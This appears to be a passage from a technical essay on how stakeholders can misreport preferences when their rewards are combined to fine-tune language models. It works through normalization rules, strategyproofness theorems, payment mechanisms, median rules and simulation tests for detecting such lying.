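The restriction to diminishing returns is another difference. It makes sense for quantities of computing time, but a list of five responses has no quantity in which returns could diminish. Gómez shows that the restriction matters a lot even when something is being divided. He lets two parties submit any increasing report under Nash's rule. If some lottery over splits gives a pair of reported rewards that no single split can match, a coin toss decides who gets everything.

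Any efficient division can then be an equilibrium outcome, as long as both parties like it at least as much as the coin toss. In the table above, party 1's share under the product could be anywhere from 50% to 75%, whereas the restriction to diminishing returns forces it to 50%. Gómez also finds that moving first is an advantage. A party that can commit to its report before the other can choose its favourite division in that range, so the deadline for reports would matter.

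The last difference is that with one good, a party can guarantee half without knowing anything about the other party, but with several, it has to know the market prices, which depend on everybody's true preferences. If party 2 valued computing time at 0.7 and labelling at 0.3, the prices would be 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.5 each. Stakeholders who report repeatedly might find the right prices by trial and error, but those who report once would have to guess.

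### When everybody polarizes

Suppose stakeholders face a shared choice and their range-normalized rewards are summed. If every stakeholder reports only 0s and 1s, the rule becomes approval voting, as Dhillon and Mertens expected, and an option's total is the number of stakeholders who gave it a 1.

When there are two stakeholders and both misreport, the result is often a tie. In the running example, stakeholder 2 gives 1 to C only, and stakeholder 1's best reply is to give 1 to both A and B, so all three options tie at 1. If the developer breaks ties at random, stakeholder 1 expects a raw reward of 6.67, compared with 5.5 if it had supported A alone, and neither stakeholder can gain by changing its report. The expected normalized total is 1.1, compared with 1.2 for A, which would win if both reported honestly.

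With more stakeholders, the result depends on where each of them draws the line between 0 and 1. Suppose nine stakeholders have these true scores:

| Number of stakeholders | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

When everyone reports honestly, Y has the highest total, 6.0, against 4.0 for X and 3.8 for Z. If the stakeholders know nothing about each other and each gives 1 to the options above their own average, Y still wins, with 5 against 4 for X and 3 for Z.

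If all stakeholders know that only two particular options can win, range, variance and unit-sum normalization all become a majority vote between those two. Each stakeholder reports the largest gap between the two options that the formula allows, and under each method that gap is the same for every stakeholder.

### Whether mass misreporting does harm

Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, disputes the common assumption that strategic voting is bad for the group. He judges a voting rule by how often it elects the utilitarian winner, the candidate with the highest total utility. He reports that strategic voting raised this frequency in his models of every commonly used rule he had studied. He attributes this to candidates with broad support attracting more strategic votes than candidates with passionate supporters and many enemies.

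Under unit-sum normalization, a strategic stakeholder puts everything on one option. If all nine stakeholders back their favourite, X wins with 4 votes, although five of them consider it the worst option. But Z's three supporters each lose only 0.2 by settling for Y. If they switch, Y wins by 5 to 4 and the group gets its best option. Y's two supporters could switch to Z instead, which would also be an equilibrium, but they would lose 0.6 each. The stakeholders who care least about the difference are the most likely to switch, so switching conveys how strong preferences are, which a vote for one's favourite doesn't.

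This is a good argument about rules that hide the strength of preferences, but it is weaker for summed range scores. Honest range scores already elect the option with the highest normalized total, so lying can't improve the result by that measure. Lehtinen acknowledges this property of honest range voting, but adds that the rule is so easy to manipulate that few theorists expect it to elect the utilitarian winner in practice.

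Misreporting changes the winner if we add two more of X's supporters. The honest totals become 6.0 for X and 6.8 for Y, so Y should still win. But if everybody gives 1 to the options above their own average, X wins by 6 to 5, even though its true total is 12% lower than Y's.

The loss can be larger when stakeholders know which options could win. Suppose 51 stakeholders score X at 1, Y at 0.99 and Z at 0, while 49 score Y at 1 and the other two at 0. If nobody knows which options are in contention, all 100 give Y a 1 and Y wins. If everybody knows that the contest is between X and Y, the 51 lower Y to 0 and X wins by 51 to 49. The true total falls from 99.5 to 51 so that 51 people can each gain 0.01. Here, knowing which options could win prevents a compromise, whereas under unit-sum normalization it helped the nine stakeholders reach one.

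Lehtinen's other argument weakens the case for any particular normalization. Theorists compare rules by the conditions they satisfy when people are honest, but he argues that strategic voting can make any rule violate any condition on which the usual rules differ. Suppose a developer adds an exact copy of Z to the example with eleven stakeholders. Under range normalization, the copy can't change the honest result. But it lowers the average value of the options to X's six supporters from 0.47 to 0.35. Y is now above that average, so they give Y a 1 as well, and Y wins with 11 instead of losing with 5. Resistance to redundant options was the best argument for range normalization earlier, but it holds only if adding an option doesn't change how people score the others.

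It may still be fairer for everyone to misreport than for only a few to do so. Suppose two parties' true rewards are the square root of their share of computing time. If one is honest and the other tells the most effective lie, the honest party gets between 17% of the time (at $p = 1$) and 38% (at the minimum), compared with half if both lie. The choice of $p$ therefore matters again when only one party lies. By contrast, Velez (2012), in *Sincere and sophisticated players in the envy-free allocation problem*, studies rules that divide indivisible goods and money so that nobody envies anybody else according to the reports. Velez finds that under such a rule, an agent who expects the worst of the possible equilibria loses nothing by committing to tell the truth.

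### Effort instead of reports

A result in Ray and Ueda's *Egalitarianism and Incentives* (1996) seems to favour a low $p$. In their model, people choose how hard to work on a joint project, and a planner then divides the output to maximize a welfare function. The planner sees everybody's effort but can't commit in advance to punishing anyone who works less. Their main family of welfare functions ranks outcomes as the power mean does. In a symmetric group, each symmetric equilibrium has a counterpart at any lower $p$ with an equal or smaller shortfall in production. When the welfare function is the minimum, the shortfall disappears.

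Suppose two people each have a utility of $\ln c - e^2/2$, where $c$ is their consumption and $e$ their effort, and total output is the sum of their efforts. It would be best for both to choose an effort of 1. A planner who maximizes the sum of utilities divides the output equally regardless of who worked, so each person keeps only half of any extra output they produce and chooses an effort of 0.71. A planner who maximizes the lower of the two utilities makes them equal. Whoever works less then consumes less, and neither person can gain unless the other does too, so both choose 1.

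The agents in this model choose effort, not reports, and the planner knows how burdensome they find that effort. Ray and Ueda say that their results lose all relevance if nobody can observe effort. A developer who aggregates rewards faces a similar problem, because a stakeholder's own report is usually the only evidence of how badly off they would be. At the minimum, a planner who had to ask people how burdensome their work was would give them a reason to exaggerate, since reporting a greater burden would bring them more consumption.

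## Testing for misreporting and reducing its gain in model training

In the earlier sections, a stakeholder gains from lying by changing which option wins. Training a language model shifts probability between responses and seldom picks a single winner. It usually includes a penalty for moving far from the model's starting behaviour, so a small lie can bring a small gain.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies this situation. Several groups each report a reward model and a group size, and the developer trains one model to maximize the size-weighted sum of rewards minus the penalty. All scores are non-negative, and each group's scores either add up to 1 or have a maximum of 1.

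Without payments, a group can provably gain by lying whatever the others report, as long as its scores aren't all equal and its lowest score is above 0. The proof assumes that training never drives a response's probability to zero. The group lowers its score for its least favourite response and, if scores must add up to 1, raises the score of its favourite to match. The trained model then produces the group's least favourite response less often.

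Range normalization prevents this particular lie, because everyone's lowest score is already 0. Another of their theorems covers that case: for a broad class of smooth penalties, the truth is suboptimal unless a certain gradient is zero for every response, which they argue is unlikely. The reason is easiest to see for the most common penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With penalty strength $\lambda$, the trained model gives response $x$ the probability

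$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,\exp\!\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x)\Bigr),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $w_i$ is the size of group $i$. If a group raises its reported score for $x$, the model takes probability from every other response in proportion and gives it to $x$. The group gains if $x$ is better than what the model produces on average and loses if it is worse. This holds however large the change, so the best report under range normalization gives 1 to every response above the resulting average and 0 to every response below it.

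Suppose the starting model gives the running example's five options equal probability, both sizes are 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1. With honest range-normalized scores, the trained model produces A 67% of the time and C 24%, and stakeholder 2's expected reward is 0.39. If stakeholder 2 lowers its score for A from 0.2 to 0.15, its expected reward rises to 0.45. The same lie would not change the outcome under a rule that picks the single best option, because the score for A would have to fall below 0.1 to change the choice. If stakeholder 2 reports 0 for everything except C, its expected reward under the trained model rises to 0.72.

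### Experiments with language models

Sun and colleagues also tested false reports using Llama-2 7B, an open model Meta released in 2023. In one game, one group wants harmless answers and the other wants funny ones. In the second game, one group wants faithful summaries and the other wants high-quality ones. The groups' sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. Retraining for every false report would have taken a lot of compute, so they trained one model per reward, mixed the two in various proportions, and used the rule to choose among the mixtures.

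They tested two kinds of misreporting. In the first, a group overstates its size by a factor $\alpha$, which requires no knowledge of the other group. In the second, it reports $\beta$ times its own reward plus $(1-\beta)$ times the other group's. With $\beta = 2$, for example, it doubles its own scores and subtracts the other group's. Without payments, the misreporting group's true reward rose as $\alpha$ or $\beta$ increased.

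Llama-2 is very weak by current standards, but this matters less here than in most experiments, because the model's ability affects the result only through the compromises it makes possible between the two rewards. A stronger model might be both funny and harmless, so the two rewards would conflict less. The narrow range of lies tested is a bigger limitation, since a group that tried a wider range might gain more.

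A simulation with three groups, which want helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, shows how large the effect can be. It uses rewards measured in an earlier paper. The table gives results for the helpfulness group. That group's reward is summed over its members, and we calculated the other groups' reward and the payment by subtraction.

| True sizes | Report | Own reward | Other groups' reward | Payment | Reward minus payment |
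|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 3 | Honest | 1.05 | 5.89 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Size doubled | 3.54 | 1.14 | 5.37 | −1.83 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Size tripled | 4.00 | 0 | 6.51 | −2.51 |
| 3, 1, 4 | Honest | 0.79 | 4.58 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 3, 1, 4 | $\beta = 2$ | 2.66 | 0.88 | 3.70 | −1.04 |
| 3, 1, 4 | $\beta = 3$ | 3.00 | 0 | 4.58 | −1.58 |

Without payments, the largest lie in each case gave the liar its highest possible reward and left the others with nothing. Small lies sometimes had no effect. For example, overstating the size by half changed nothing in the first case, probably because the rule had only a few models to choose from.

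### Lies through feature weights

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, model each labeller's reward as a weighted sum of known features of a response. They show that a single labeller can gain by misreporting, whether training maximizes the sum of rewards or the lowest reward.

Their example for the lowest reward has two responses, a with features (½, ½) and b with features (¾, 0). Labeller 1's true weights are (1, 0), so it cares only about the first feature, and labeller 2's are (½, ½). Labeller 1 lies by reporting (1, −1), pretending to dislike the second feature, which only response a has.

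| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1, truthful | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeller 1, false | 0 | 0.75 |
| Labeller 2, truthful | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Minimum, both truthful | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Minimum after the lie | 0 | 0.375 |

Response b now wins, which raises labeller 1's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers labeller 2's from 0.5 to 0.375. If the rewards were summed, b would have won with honest reports, so only the minimum gives labeller 1 a reason to lie here. The rewards in this example aren't normalized, but the example with eleven stakeholders showed that the minimum can also be gamed after range normalization.

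The same lie also works when the aggregate is a sum, if labeller 2's weights are (0, 1). Response a wins by 1 to 0.75 under honest reports, but b wins by 0.75 to 0.5 after the lie. Scaling every list of weights to length 1 doesn't prevent this, because b still wins by 0.53 to 0.5.

Scaling prevents the manipulation in their most dramatic example. One labeller out of $k$ gets nothing from response a and a tiny reward of $\varepsilon$ from b, while all the others like a and get nothing from b. This labeller lies, claiming to care only about a feature that b has in abundance and that nobody really values. Response b then wins, which gives the liar $\varepsilon$ but loses nearly all of the total reward. The lie works because the others' weights are so small that together they count for no more than the liar's. If every labeller's list of weights were scaled to length 1, nine honest labellers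 would outvote the liar by about nine to one.

### What a strategyproof rule gives up

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a strategyproof training rule can't guarantee more than $1/k$ of the highest possible total reward, where $k$ is the number of labellers. For rules that choose a single response, this follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under that theorem, if three or more options can win and people may rank them in any order, every strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, which always picks one fixed person's favourite.

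A dictatorship can pick a response with a far lower total score than the best one. Suppose ten stakeholders each give 1 to a different response, 0.99 to the same compromise response, and 0 to everything else. The compromise has a total of 9.9, but a dictatorship picks one stakeholder's favourite, which has a total of 1.

For rules that choose a lottery, the proof relies on a later theorem of Gibbard's about rankings. That theorem requires honesty to be best for every reward function that fits a ranking, but the proof uses only one reward function per ranking, so this step seems incomplete. With raw rewards, a shorter argument reaches the same bound. Suppose each of $k$ stakeholders scores a different response at 1 and the rest at 0. At least one of them gets its favourite with a probability of at most $1/k$. If that stakeholder's scores were a million times larger, a strategyproof rule would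 have to give its favourite the same probability, because otherwise the stakeholder could gain either by inflating its scores when they are small or by shrinking them when they are large. With the larger scores, the expected total reward is therefore at most about $1/k$ of the maximum.

This argument no longer works after normalization, which removes the free unit. The relevant result is then a theorem that the economist Aanund Hylland proved in 1980. It covers rules that take numerical scores and return a lottery, under these conditions:

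- There are at least three options, and stakeholders may have any reward function over them.
- Nobody can ever raise their expected reward by misreporting.
- If one option is everybody's favourite, the rule chooses it with certainty. This condition is called unanimity.

Every such rule is a random dictatorship, which selects one stakeholder with fixed probabilities and picks that person's favourite. The strength of preferences has no effect, so asking for scores instead of a favourite gains nothing.

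The loss can be small or large. In the running example, choosing A or C with equal probability gives an expected normalized total of 1.15, close to A's 1.2. In the example with ten stakeholders and a compromise, random dictatorship gets 1 out of a possible 9.9.

Unanimity may look too weak to matter, but without it a strategyproof rule can respond to how strongly people feel. Let the rule choose option $x$ with probability

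$$\frac{1}{m} + c\sum_i \tilde r_i(x),$$

where $m$ is the number of options, $\tilde r_i$ is stakeholder $i$'s variance-normalized report, and $c$ is small enough that no probability can be negative. A stakeholder's report affects its own expected reward only through the sum of $\tilde r_i(x)$ times its true score. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as before, the truth is then always the best report, whatever the others do.

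But $c$ has to be very small. In the running example it can be at most 0.05, and that value gives A to E probabilities of 25%, 22%, 26%, 16% and 11%. The expected total is 0.87, barely better than the 0.74 from picking at random. Even an option that everybody hated would be chosen fairly often.

### Payments

Hylland's theorem assumes that the rule can't charge anybody. Sun and colleagues make honest reporting optimal by adapting the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each group for the reward the others lose because of its presence. In the table with three groups, the others would get 6.51 without the helpfulness group and get 5.89 when it reports honestly, so it pays 0.62. If it triples its reported size, the others get nothing and it pays 6.51 for a reward of 4.00.

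The payment gives each group a reason to maximize the total reward across all groups. A group's reward minus its payment equals that total minus what the other groups could have had without it. The group can't affect the amount subtracted, so it does best by helping the developer maximize the total, which it does by reporting honestly. If training includes a penalty, the penalty counts as part of the total.

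Sun and colleagues show that if the reward models the developer uses are within $\epsilon$ of the reported ones, a group with $w$ members can gain at most $2w\epsilon$ by misreporting its reward. They also show that for common penalties, including KL, any other payment rule that makes honesty optimal can differ from theirs only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

Computing the payments takes a lot of compute because the developer must train a separate model without each group to find out what the others would have had in its absence. With ten groups, that means eleven training runs, including the main one. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer can look for the best alternative among checkpoints saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it can stop the additional runs early, which preserves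 honesty in theory but may require the developer to pay some groups.

The mechanism can fail to deter lying because it treats a point of normalized reward as worth one unit of money to everybody. Suppose the rule picks one option in the running example and charges one dollar per point. Stakeholder 2 could make C win by lying, which would raise its reward by 0.8 points and cost it $0.90. This would leave stakeholder 2 worse off if it values a point at $1, but much better off if it values a point at $10. The developer could instead ask stakeholders to report in dollars, which would make normalization unnecessary but give more influence to people with more money.

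### Payments below p = 1

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves charge works only when the objective is a sum of the groups' rewards. Sun and colleagues note that it therefore doesn't extend to the Nash product ($p = 0$) or to maximizing the minimum.

When rewards are aggregated by taking their minimum, there may be no payment rule that prevents misreporting. Suppose two buyers divide one good, and each buyer's reward is its value per unit times its share. Buyer 2 has a value of 1. The minimum is largest when the two rewards are equal, so buyer 1 gets half the good if it reports a value of 1 and a quarter if it reports 3. A payment rule could charge buyer 1 extra for reporting 1. If its true value is 1, the additional quarter is worth 0.25 to it, so it will claim 3 if the extra charge exceeds 0.25. If its true value is 3, the additional quarter is worth 0.75, so the charge must be at least 0.75 to stop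 it from claiming 1, and no charge meets both conditions.

For $p$ between 0 and 1, a buyer with a higher value gets more of the good, so the conflict doesn't arise. Take two buyers with values of 3 and 1 per unit and $p = 0.5$. The mechanism of Goel and Plaut divides the good in proportion to the reported values. If buyer 2 reports 1 and buyer 1 reports $b$, buyer 1 pays

$$\ln(1+b) - \frac{b}{1+b}.$$

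An honest report of 3 gets buyer 1 three-quarters of the good for a payment of 0.64, a net benefit of 1.61. Halving or doubling the report reduces the net benefit to 1.48.

Goel and Plaut prove that this payment rule is unique up to a constant, so no simpler rule can replace it. They admit that the formula's complexity may make it hard to convince people that honesty is in their interest. The mechanism also requires the developer to know how quickly each buyer's returns diminish, which leaves only one unknown number per buyer. A reward function over language model responses has far more unknowns.

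Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, design payments for a different kind of feedback. Each labeller gives a probability to every answer instead of choosing one. If $P_i(a)$ is labeller $i$'s probability for answer $a$, the combined probability is

$$q(a) \propto \Bigl(\sum_i P_i(a)^{\alpha}\Bigr)^{1/\alpha}.$$

This is the power mean applied to probabilities and rescaled to add up to 1, with $\alpha$ in place of the $p$ used elsewhere.

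In their example of a lie, the rule takes the minimum reported probability for each answer and rescales these minimums to sum to 1. One labeller's true probabilities for two answers are 0.6 and 0.4, and everybody else reports 0.2 and 0.8. If the first labeller reports honestly, the minimums are 0.2 and 0.4, so the combined probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. If the first labeller reports 13/15 and 2/15 instead, the minimums are 0.2 and 2/15, and the combined probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the labeller's true probabilities.

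This lie works no matter how many labellers disagree. With ten honest opponents and the geometric mean, the liar could raise the probability of its favoured answer to 0.6, but only by reporting a probability of about 99.999999%. With a plain average ($\alpha = 1$), it could raise that probability only from 0.24 to 0.27, even if it reported probabilities of 1 and 0.

Park and colleagues assume that a labeller's dissatisfaction is the distance between its true opinion and the combined one. They charge each labeller for the extra distance it causes the others, as in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, and prove that honest reporting is then optimal for each labeller. They also show that for every finite $\alpha$ there is a measure of distance for which the power-mean rule minimizes the sum of distances.

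This extends payments below $p = 1$ only by maximizing a sum in another form. The same approach would work for the Nash product, because maximizing a product is the same as maximizing a sum of logarithms. Honesty would then be optimal for somebody to whom an outcome is worth, in money, the logarithm of their reward. Similarly, Park and colleagues' guarantee requires labellers to care about the particular distance that fits the developer's choice of $\alpha$. Changing $\alpha$ to help a minority doesn't change what labellers care about, so the guarantee may then fail.

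Someone also has to collect the money, and Park and colleagues suggest that a government could tax labellers or a company could adjust their pay. This is easier to imagine for paid contractors than for the public.

### Medians

A rule without payments can avoid both theorems if it restricts what people may disagree about. Kleine Buening and colleagues take the median of the labellers' weights for each feature and train the model on the medians. Raising a weight that is already above the median doesn't change the median, so labellers no longer gain by exaggerating.

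Their main assumption is that the model can adjust each feature independently. The best model for a list of weights then sets each feature to its maximum if the weight is positive and to its minimum if the weight is negative. Only the sign of the median matters, so the rule is a majority vote on the direction of each feature. Nobody can gain by voting against the direction they want. The rule doesn't need a common scale either, because multiplying somebody's weights by a positive number doesn't change their signs.

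The assumption is demanding. Suppose the model can produce only the responses a and b from the earlier example, and three labellers have these weights:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Labeller 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Labeller 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Median | 0.7 | 0.4 |

With the median weights, a scores 0.55 and b scores 0.525, so a wins. Labeller 1 prefers b, by 0.75 to 0.70. If it reports a weight of 0 for feature 2, the median weight for that feature falls to 0.2 and b wins by 0.525 to 0.45. Features of real responses often depend on each other in this way. For example, a more thorough answer is usually longer.

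In practice the developer has to estimate the weights from comparisons, so the full algorithm puts a margin of error around each labeller's estimate and chooses the model with the best worst-case performance within those margins. Estimation errors can flip the sign of a median, so honesty is only approximately optimal. With $n$ comparisons per labeller and $d$ features, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The gain also depends on how well the comparisons cover everything the model might do, because a liar could push training towards any model. Ordinary guarantees for learning from comparisons need good coverage only of the best model.

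The larger drawback is that a median doesn't reflect how much people care. Suppose 51 stakeholders slightly dislike a feature, with a weight of −0.1, and 49 want it badly, with a weight of 1. The weights add up to 43.9, so maximizing the sum would set the feature to its maximum. The median is −0.1, so the median rule sets it to its minimum. If the feature runs from −1 to 1, the total reward is −43.9 instead of 43.9.

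Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the loss disappears as the number of labellers and the amount of data grow. But their proof assumes that the median is close to the mean in any large population, which holds for symmetric populations but not for this one. The loss per person would be the same with 51 million people against 49 million. A developer should check how skewed the weights are before relying on this result.

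### A test before use

Since no rule is safe, useful and free of charge, a developer needs to know how much lying would pay under the rules it is considering. It can find out with a simulation:

1. Choose a set of reward functions to treat as true. Scores that people gave before they knew the rule are a good source. Scores they gave afterwards may already be lies, so the developer should add some invented profiles.
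2. For each stakeholder, search for the report that most increases its true reward while the others stay honest. Good starting points are a polarized report for each possible cut between high and low scores, a flattened report for each pair of options, and a report that gives everything to one option. Small random changes to the best of these may improve it further. The search should also include overstated group sizes and duplicate stakeholders.
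3. Record the liar's gain as a share of its own range, the loss to each other stakeholder, and the smallest lie that achieves most of the gain, since a small lie can pass for noise.
4. Repeat for each normalization, value of $p$ and score floor, with the same reference set throughout.

Training a new model for every false report would take far too long. The developer can instead use each rule to select from a fixed set of models, as Sun and colleagues did, or directly calculate the probabilities that training would produce for a stored sample of responses.

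The table shows the test for the running example with range normalization, a sum and a KL penalty. Because the best report here uses only 0 and 1, the search needs to check at most four reports per stakeholder.

| $\lambda$ | Liar | Best report (A to E) | Liar's reward, honest | Liar's reward, lying | Other's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Stakeholder 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.771 | 0.894 | 0.139 |
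| 0.1 | Stakeholder 2 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.387 | 0.723 | 0.378 |
| 1 | Stakeholder 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.526 | 0.546 | 0.022 |
| 1 | Stakeholder 2 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.012 |

A stronger penalty cuts the largest gain from lying from 0.34 to 0.02, but the model also learns less from every stakeholder. The total reward with honest reports falls from 1.16 to 0.92, compared with 0.74 for the starting model. In this example, even the worst lie at $\lambda = 0.1$ leaves a total of 1.12, so the weaker penalty gives a better total with or without lying. Stakeholder 1 might still prefer the stronger penalty, since that lie leaves it with a reward of 0.39.

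A rule that ignored everyone's reports would have a gain from lying of zero, so that gain is not enough to choose a rule. It is more useful to compare the true rewards each rule delivers after the best lie, including the lowest.

The test can understate the gain from lying because the search may miss a beneficial lie, especially when there are many responses. It can also overstate the gain because it assumes that the liar knows everybody else's report. To correct for this assumption, the developer can draw the others' reports at random and look for one lie that benefits the liar on average. The developer can also let every stakeholder respond to the others' lies in turn, since equilibrium outcomes can differ greatly from those with a single liar.

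### Warning signs in reports

After collecting reports, a developer can look for patterns that lying would produce. All of them have innocent explanations too.

| Pattern | Lie it may indicate | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scores piled up at both ends | Polarizing under range normalization | The person really sees two kinds of response, or the labels on the scale encourage extreme scores |
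| Two extreme scores and the rest in the middle | Flattening under variance normalization | The person has no opinion on most of the responses |
| Gibberish with an average score | Raising options that can't win, to shrink the spread | A reward model has guessed badly about unfamiliar text |
| Scores that contradict the same person's pairwise choices | Any false spacing | Tiredness, a change of mind, or a different reading of the two questions |
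| Scores that change once people learn the rule | A response to the rule | People thought harder when the result mattered |
| Nearly identical reports from several accounts | Fake stakeholders | Members of one community agree |

Such patterns are weak evidence against any one person. Suppose 5% of stakeholders lie, and a pattern appears in 90% of liars' reports and 20% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 stakeholders, the developer would flag 45 liars and 190 honest people, so about four out of five accusations would be wrong. In practice, more than 20% of honest people may have polarized scores. In the French voting experiment, relabelling the scale alone made scores look polarized, although nothing was at stake.

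Contradictions between reported rewards and pairwise choices are more informative because the developer can test them. If stakeholder 1 reports 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, it claims that B is no better than E. The developer can ask it to choose between responses like B and responses like E on ten prompts. An indifferent stakeholder would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the B-like response all ten times. Choices between getting B for certain and a gamble on A or E would test the spacing of the rewards more precisely, although many people find such questions difficult.

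This check catches only careless liars. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, a dishonest labeller answers every comparison as if its false weights were true, so its scores and choices agree. When someone's answers contradict each other, it is therefore better to ask them again than to reduce their weight in the aggregate. A penalty for inconsistency would fall mostly on people who were tired or undecided, and a careful liar would avoid it.
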